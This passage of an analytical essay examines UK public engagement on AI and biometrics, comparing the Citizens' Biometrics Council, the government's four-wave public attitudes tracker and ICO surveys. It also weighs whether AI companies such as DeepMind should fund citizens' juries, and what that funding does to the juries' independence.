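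The members' main demand was new legislation, which the ICO had no power to make. The Home Office has since consulted on a legal framework for police use of biometrics. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) welcomed the aim of greater clarity and argued that data protection law must stay central. The Council deserves at most part of the credit for the consultation, because the Court of Appeal had found "fundamental deficiencies" in the law on police facial recognition in August 2020, before the Council had finished. The consultation covers only law enforcement, but members also wanted rules for shops and gyms.

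Each returning member received £130, a total of £3,900 for all 30. In 2019 the ICO had paid its 36 jurors a total of £18,000, before expenses. Neither total includes the cost of facilitators or staff. The recall was cheap partly because the institute had already paid for months of teaching.

The recalled panel was also less representative. Eighteen of the 50 members didn't take up the invitation, and anyone who thought the first exercise had been pointless had little reason to come back. Those who returned knew far more about biometrics than most people. One had mentioned the subject to their mother, who had never heard of it. The institute also wrote its account of the recall with input from the ICO, so the regulator had some say in how members' criticism of the ICO was presented.

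The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with randomly chosen members. If the assembly replaced its members regularly, it could keep its experience without relying on the same few volunteers, but it would need continuing funds, which the Council never had.

### The government's tracker survey

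The Ada Lovelace Institute still uses surveys. It and The Alan Turing Institute have recently surveyed random samples of the public twice about particular uses of AI, because earlier surveys had often asked about AI or automation in general. The first round covered 17 uses. The CDEI designed its survey mainly to be repeated.

The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to promote responsible use of data and AI, and renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. The CDEI argued in *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022) that it couldn't support trustworthy innovation without understanding the public's priorities and concerns. Its tracker survey had four waves. A survey that repeats its questions can show whether those concerns are growing, which the RSA's single YouGov survey could not.

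| Wave | Fieldwork | Online interviews | Telephone interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2021 to January 2022 | 4,250 | 200 |
| 2 | June to July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 |
| 3 | August to September 2023 | 4,225 | 209 |
| 4 | July to August 2024 | 4,947 | 200 |

The telephone interviews were with people who use little digital technology and whom an online survey would probably miss. To qualify in the fourth wave, they had to meet at least three of five conditions, such as rarely using email or finding smartphones difficult.

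The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports results up to the survey's fourth wave. The share of online respondents who said they could at least partly explain what AI is rose from 57% in the second wave to 66% in the third and 71% in the fourth. Greater familiarity did not clearly make people more comfortable with AI. Asked for one word to describe how they felt about it, respondents in 2024 most often chose "scary". The share who agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society rose only from 40% to 44% over the four waves.

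Trust in the government to act in people's best interest rose faster, from 31% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. The tracker could not show why, but a general election brought in a new government between those two waves, which may explain the rise better than anything officials did with data.

The telephone interviews showed a difference that an online survey alone would have missed. Among both telephone and online respondents, 43% expected AI to be good for society. But only 17% of telephone respondents expected it to be good for them personally, compared with 39% online. The unit reports just 77 telephone answers to this question, which implies a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

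Another of the unit's comparisons is much weaker. The unit reports that 93% of telephone respondents saw the sale of data for profit as a risk, against 54% online. Elsewhere it says the online figure is the share who put this among the three greatest risks. Telephone respondents can't have been limited to three, because their percentages for six risks add up to more than 500%. Much of the apparent gap may come from differences in how the question was asked.

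In the fourth wave the unit also made people choose, much as the ICO had done with its jurors. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary schemes for sharing personal data and picked the one they preferred. The organisations involved accounted for more than 70% of the preferences, the safeguards for 15% and the purpose for 12%. The low figure for safeguards seems to contradict the Council, whose members cared a great deal about them. But the survey offered fairly modest safeguards, such as time limits on access, and didn't include a new law or heavier penalties. Respondents also couldn't refuse to share data.

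The CDEI commissioned discussions as well as surveys. In 2021 the research company BritainThinks asked members of the public how open organisations should be about decisions made with algorithms. Peppin reports that participants wanted a plain account for everyone of what data a system uses and how, and technical detail for experts and anyone else who was interested. A questionnaire could have measured support for that arrangement only if someone had already thought of it.

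The fourth wave appears to have been the last. In January 2025 the government divided the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's work among other teams in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its public attitudes researchers joined the digital inclusion team, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved digital inclusion to the department for digital and culture, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

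Shortly before it closed, DSIT (2026) published the first year of a much larger survey of 30,698 people, who could answer online or on paper. At least 70% agreed that government legislation was needed for each of four purposes, including making AI safer and reducing bias. The survey also found that 64% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, 20 points more than in the tracker's last wave. Much of that difference could reflect a change in method rather than a change in opinion, because DSIT wrote to randomly chosen addresses, whereas the tracker had filled quotas from online panels. A tracker is useful only while its method stays the same, and this series broke after less than three years.

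### Facial recognition by survey and by panel

The ICO used a survey when it returned to facial recognition in 2025. After holding focus groups, the research agency Revealing Reality questioned 3,216 people that February, and 63% were comfortable with police use of the technology. After weighting, the sample was as precise as one of about 2,200 people, with a margin of error of roughly two points. The margin for 50 people chosen at random would be about 14 points, and the Council's members weren't chosen at random, so a panel of that size can't be used to measure how common an opinion is.

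The survey could also rank uses by how comfortable people were with them. Respondents were most comfortable with the police using facial recognition to find missing people (78%), and less so with the police using it to monitor protests (63%) or to identify people with mobile devices (61%). The Council's recommendation on crime prevention begins "Mixed views". The Council accepted cameras watching crowds outside a railway station but rejected body-worn ones because of their effect on black people and other ethnic minorities.

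Members of the Council could explain that objection at length. One young black man asked whether the stigma he already faced would become part of the technology and be shared by the people using it. Others replied that software might be less biased than officers. A national average is a poor guide to a small group's experience, and only 189 of the 4,947 online respondents in the tracker's fourth wave were black. That is enough for a rough estimate of what black people think, which the Council couldn't provide, but survey respondents never have to answer one another's arguments. Participants in the ICO's focus groups gave some reasons for their views, including worries about "bad apples" among the police, but they had only two hours and no series of expert witnesses.

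The results of the two methods differ most on regulation. In the 2025 survey, 48% thought the rules on police use were appropriate and another 38% were neutral, which the researchers took as a sign that many people didn't know the rules. Council members, who had heard from regulators how several bodies divided up the oversight, wanted new law and a single authority. Learning about the rules may well have made them more critical. But the Council met about five years before the survey, and Peppin gives no count of members' views on regulation before and after the workshops, so the size of any effect is unknown.

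The survey and the Council also differed on how open the police should be about when they use the cameras. In the survey, 61% put effectiveness ahead of transparency and accepted that, if it made people safer, the police might not always tell the public. The Council said in one recommendation that biometrics are acceptable "as long as we know they're being used" and people can investigate that use themselves. Survey respondents had to choose between safety and openness, while the Council's members could ask for both. A minister deciding whether police must put up signs near their cameras would need the survey to estimate how many people would accept having no signs, and the Council to learn what else people would want, such as a way to challenge a false match.

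## Whether AI companies should pay for public engagement

DeepMind, which paid for the RSA's jury, was developing AI products to sell, unlike the ICO, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the CDEI. When the RSA announced the project in 2017, it wrote that it and DeepMind would "co-produce" a series of events, with the RSA running juries on AI in criminal justice and democratic debate. One reader asked in the comments how independent the project would be of DeepMind and its parent, Alphabet. The RSA replied that its own team was running it and would set up an advisory board separate from both companies, which "should address any concerns about commercial influence".

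The reply overstated what an advisory board can do. A board can check whether the choice of witnesses is balanced, but it can't make a company act on a jury's conclusions or stop the company from using the jury in its publicity.

The RSA wrote in its 2019 report that it and DeepMind had worked together throughout the project. But it also stated that DeepMind neither devised nor delivered the jury, which makes it hard to see what DeepMind co-produced. Perhaps the plan changed, or perhaps "co-produce" was only a polite term for funding. Balaram and colleagues also wrote that their 2018 report, which made the case for holding the jury, would have been impossible without the "generous support" of DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit the company had launched in October 2017.

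### The case for company money

Public engagement is expensive, and AI companies profit from the technology that makes it necessary, so it seems fair that they should pay for it rather than taxpayers or charities. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) accepted part of this argument on the company's behalf, writing that technologists "must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work". The new unit would do its own research and pay others to do more.

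DeepMind also gave its money early. The RSA's jury first met nine months before the ICO's juries and more than a year and a half before the Citizens' Biometrics Council. The ICO recruited its jurors using a survey question from a report that DeepMind had supported.

A company can also act on what it hears, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute could only pass its Council's recommendations to others. The best example is a meeting held by DeepMind Health, the part of DeepMind that worked with the NHS. *Stop, look and listen to the people you want to help* (Evans and Ganin, 2018) describes how patients and other members of the public discussed principles for how DeepMind Health should operate, with the research company Ipsos MORI running the meeting. Only DeepMind could put those principles into practice. Evans and Ganin were reassured that the company was asking about matters on which its own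 staff were unsure. But participants warned that contracts might come before ethics, and Evans and Ganin expected the temptation to break the principles to grow once there was market share to win. Though sympathetic to the company, they wanted public policy to catch up before then rather than rely on its good intentions.

DeepMind paid for public education too. The day after DeepMind launched its ethics unit, the Royal Society (2017) announced that the two would "work together to produce" a series of public lectures on AI. By the following April, the Royal Society (2018) described DeepMind as the series' supporter and had a steering group chaired by the scientist Angela McLean. Such lectures were needed, because only one in ten people in the UK recognised the term "machine learning". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave the first talk, on the history, capabilities and frontiers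 of AI. He argued that developers of such a powerful technology had to engage the public about their work. Yet in a lecture, information passes mostly from the expert to the audience, and in this series the funder's chief executive introduced the subject.

In autumn 2018, the charity Involve and DeepMind ran three half-day roundtables on how to engage the public about automated decisions in public services. The guests were potential critics of DeepMind: academics, ethicists, AI scientists, business leaders, engagement specialists and people from the arts. The organisers did not include a panel of ordinary residents, because they wanted to bring the professionals together before approaching the public. Involve called the roundtables a joint project with DeepMind, which does not make clear who paid for them.

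Involve's *Drawing Out the Ethical Questions & Reviewing Existing Engagement* records that participants asked awkward questions even with DeepMind as a host. They asked whether technology companies should have to solve problems they were thought to have helped cause, and whether anyone should invite the public to take part without listening to them. In its March 2019 report on the roundtables, Involve recommended deciding before an engagement exercise began who would act on it and who would tell the public what had come of it. The report's conclusion did not assign either task to anyone, including DeepMind.

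### The case against

The most detailed British evidence about dependence on company money is about university research rather than citizens' juries. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, a New Statesman investigation, Williams (2019) used freedom of information requests to find that Oxford University had received at least £17 million from Google over five years. Much of it paid for technical research, but Google and DeepMind also supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. Lina Dencik of Cardiff University told Williams that such money creates "a level of dependency" when academics are under pressure to find outside funding. Oxford confirmed that it had not turned down any offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in that time.

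One of Williams's examples involves the right to an explanation, which the RSA's jurors wanted the law to guarantee. In January 2017 three researchers at the institute, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued in a journal article that European data law did not give people this right. They then received a grant from Google for related work, and the institute said the money had paid for a workshop inside the company. Later that year DeepMind agreed to fund a project led by Wachter on explainable and accountable algorithms. The article came before these grants, so they can't have influenced it. But a company doesn't have to influence researchers if it can choose whom to fund, and such selection is harder to detect than influence because everyone involved may be sincere.

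Williams also identified two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on holding algorithms to account that didn't acknowledge DeepMind's funding. The institute replied that outside money did not compromise its research, and that the two researchers had recently written papers that did acknowledge DeepMind, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. Google said it funded particular pieces of research, "not to shape academics' subsequent scholarship", and often disagreed with the results. Those critical papers are evidence against the simplest charge, that a grant buys agreement, but they don't show which other researchers or subjects might have received the money.

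One critic of corporate research funding, an American group called the Campaign for Accountability, counted 329 papers that Google had in some way funded on policy matters of interest to the company. It later emerged that the group had itself received money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

Evidence from inside companies is closer to the RSA's case. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people working in commercial AI labs and three outside experts about public participation. One person at a large company described a well-funded project on which staff were told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same interviewee parodied how a firm might justify itself: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

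These remarks show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted already had an interest in participation or responsible AI. People with a grievance may have been more likely to talk, and people with secrets to protect less likely. The researchers also found that, in general, companies did little of this work. It was expensive, managers often wanted to know how it would increase revenue, and nobody clearly had responsibility for it, so a company willing to pay for a jury may still have no one whose job is to use its answer. One interviewee recalled that colleagues hadn't found a broad public discussion of AI's benefits and harms useful.

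Two of the interviewees mentioned "participation washing", critics' term for involving the public to make a decision look legitimate without giving them influence over it. Balaram and colleagues place citizens' juries on the top two rungs of a ladder of public engagement, and Groves and colleagues list them among the methods that give citizens power. The RSA's jury gave its members no power over DeepMind. But it doesn't fit the definition of participation washing well, because DeepMind had not asked the jury to approve any of its decisions.

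DeepMind could gain a better reputation. An undated company page, DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world*, mentions its support for the Royal Society's discussions and the RSA's juries as part of its work with experts and the public to "find answers together". When DeepMind launched the ethics unit, Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* noted that there was no sign the unit would examine the company's own work and that a separate internal ethics board remained secret. DeepMind had already faced criticism over its access to NHS patient data, although it had an independent panel of nine experts to review its health work. A jury on other organisations' systems could make DeepMind look open to scrutiny even if its own systems were not examined.

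### Topic, witnesses, report and reply

A funder could influence a jury through the topic, the witnesses, the report or its own response, and an organiser needs a different safeguard for each.

The RSA's account is least reassuring on the choice of topic. Democratic debate was one of the two themes announced in 2017, but the jury's three case studies covered recruitment, health care and criminal justice. In 2018 Balaram and colleagues still gave political messaging as an example of what AI was helping to predict. When the RSA reused the paragraph in 2019, it replaced that example with a job candidate's likely performance. The RSA explained that it had settled on automated decisions in consultation with its advisory board, because businesses and public bodies were increasingly using them. That is a good enough reason, and nothing suggests that DeepMind asked for the change. Still, it left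 the jury without a case study on targeting voters online, the announced subject closest to Google's advertising business.

According to the RSA's summary of good practice, a commissioner may help to set the question. This lets a company that commissions a jury steer it away from the company's own conduct. An organiser could instead let residents choose some of the case studies at an opening session, and explain publicly why it dropped any announced theme. It could also require at least one case study on the funder's products.

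The advisory board that helped the RSA choose witnesses was less separate from DeepMind than the 2017 reply implied. Balaram and colleagues named Simon Burall as the board's chair. In September 2018, a month before the jury's last session, he was also a co-author of Involve's *Exploring the multiple debates about AI and ethics*, a briefing paper for the roundtables with DeepMind. The Royal Society, whose adviser Jess Montgomery had helped to teach the jurors, was holding its DeepMind-supported lectures that year. Few people in Britain had this kind of expertise, and neither connection is evidence of bias. But readers of the RSA's final report would have had to piece these connections together from other documents, which a short register of interests would have made unnecessary.

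The board also included people from the consultancy Accenture, Samsung's AI centre and a venture capital firm, so it was not independent of the industry as a whole. The ICO's opposing witnesses and outside panel protected its juries better.

The RSA's assurance that DeepMind had no role in "devising or delivering the jury" doesn't clearly cover the report, and leaves open whether the company could comment on drafts. Without a separate statement by the jurors, readers had nothing to check the report against. The interviewee who was sent back for a different answer shows why this matters. The best safeguard would be a contract that lets the organiser publish without the funder's approval, together with recommendations in the jurors' own words, like those the Ada Lovelace Institute later published for its Council. To its credit, the RSA published a long report and was open about DeepMind's funding.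 According to Groves and colleagues, companies have little incentive to publish such work, partly because they may regard their methods as commercially valuable.

The biggest gap is that the RSA's 2019 report includes no reply from DeepMind to the jurors' conditions, though it refers readers to DeepMind's blog for the company's account of its involvement. Several of those conditions, such as independent audits and limits on the data used for training, could have applied to DeepMind's own systems. The RSA had planned to bring the jurors back in autumn 2018 to hear what influential organisations thought of their conclusions, but Involve's briefing paper for the second roundtable describes the October session mainly as a closer look at explanations, with a chance for jurors to talk to a wider group.

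The RSA warned that failing to acknowledge or act on a jury's results could damage public trust. A company should therefore agree, before the jury meets, to publish a reply to each recommendation by a fixed date and to give reasons for any it rejects. It would not have to do what the 29 jurors recommended. This commitment would preserve the main advantage of company funding, which is that the organisation paying for the jury can change what it does. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation to go further, and two pointed to the patient involvement that American regulators expect from makers of medical devices. One interviewee also expected companies to look for ways round any such rule.

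### What the other funders wanted

Public and charitable commissioners also had something at stake in the answers.

| Exercise | Commissioner | Its interest | Who could act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA jury | DeepMind | Public acceptance of AI and a good reputation | DeepMind, but only for its own products |
| Juries on explanation | ICO and a publicly funded research centre in Manchester | The ICO needed workable guidance, which the government had requested after a review on growing the AI industry | ICO |
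| Citizens' Biometrics Council | Ada Lovelace Institute, founded by the charitable Nuffield Foundation | It had already called for a moratorium on facial recognition | Mainly Parliament and regulators |
| Tracker survey | CDEI, a government body | The government wanted more use of data and AI, and used such systems itself | Ministers and officials |

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine, objected to DeepMind's ethics unit soon after its launch. It argued that a unit inside the company could produce useful research but would lack the independence needed to build public confidence. It expected better arrangements to come from the Royal Society and the British Academy, working with partners that included the Nuffield Foundation. The Council was right about the need for independence, but the institutions it preferred had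 interests of their own. The Nuffield Foundation was one of the Council's funders, as the Council disclosed, and the Royal Society was about to produce its lectures with DeepMind.

Groves and colleagues worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which takes no money from technology companies. This protects it from the pressure their interviewees described, but the institute isn't neutral. It promotes public participation and has its own positions on how governments should regulate AI.

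Companies can also influence work they don't pay for. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI, about half of them from industry. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, told Williams that he had helped draft a list of "red lines", including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and social credit scores. Industry representatives and others then insisted that the phrase not appear, and the final text called these issues "critical concerns". DigitalEurope, which represented several large technology companies in the group, denied that it favoured industry. An organiser that takes company money but controls its own text may be more independent than a publicly funded one that lets companies edit its conclusions.

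Under the polluter-pays principle, a factory can be made to pay for cleaning a river without choosing the inspector. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund, while a body outside the industry decided which questions to ask and who should organise the juries. Organisers would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of another grant. The RSA, for example, worked with DeepMind again after the jury, contributing a report on AI and lifelong learning when the company, by then Google DeepMind, convened expert roundtables. There is no evidence that the prospect of further work softened the RSA's account of the jury, but a common fund would make that suspicion less plausible.

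The drawback of a common fund is that a company might pay its share and ignore the results. Such a fund suits questions about AI that affect many organisations, such as how the police should use it. For questions about one company's products, direct funding lets the people who must answer them hear the discussion. Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI* describes a responsibility to "demystify AI" and to include a broad range of voices in policy discussions. Explaining AI is the easier part, because it doesn't require the company to change anything.
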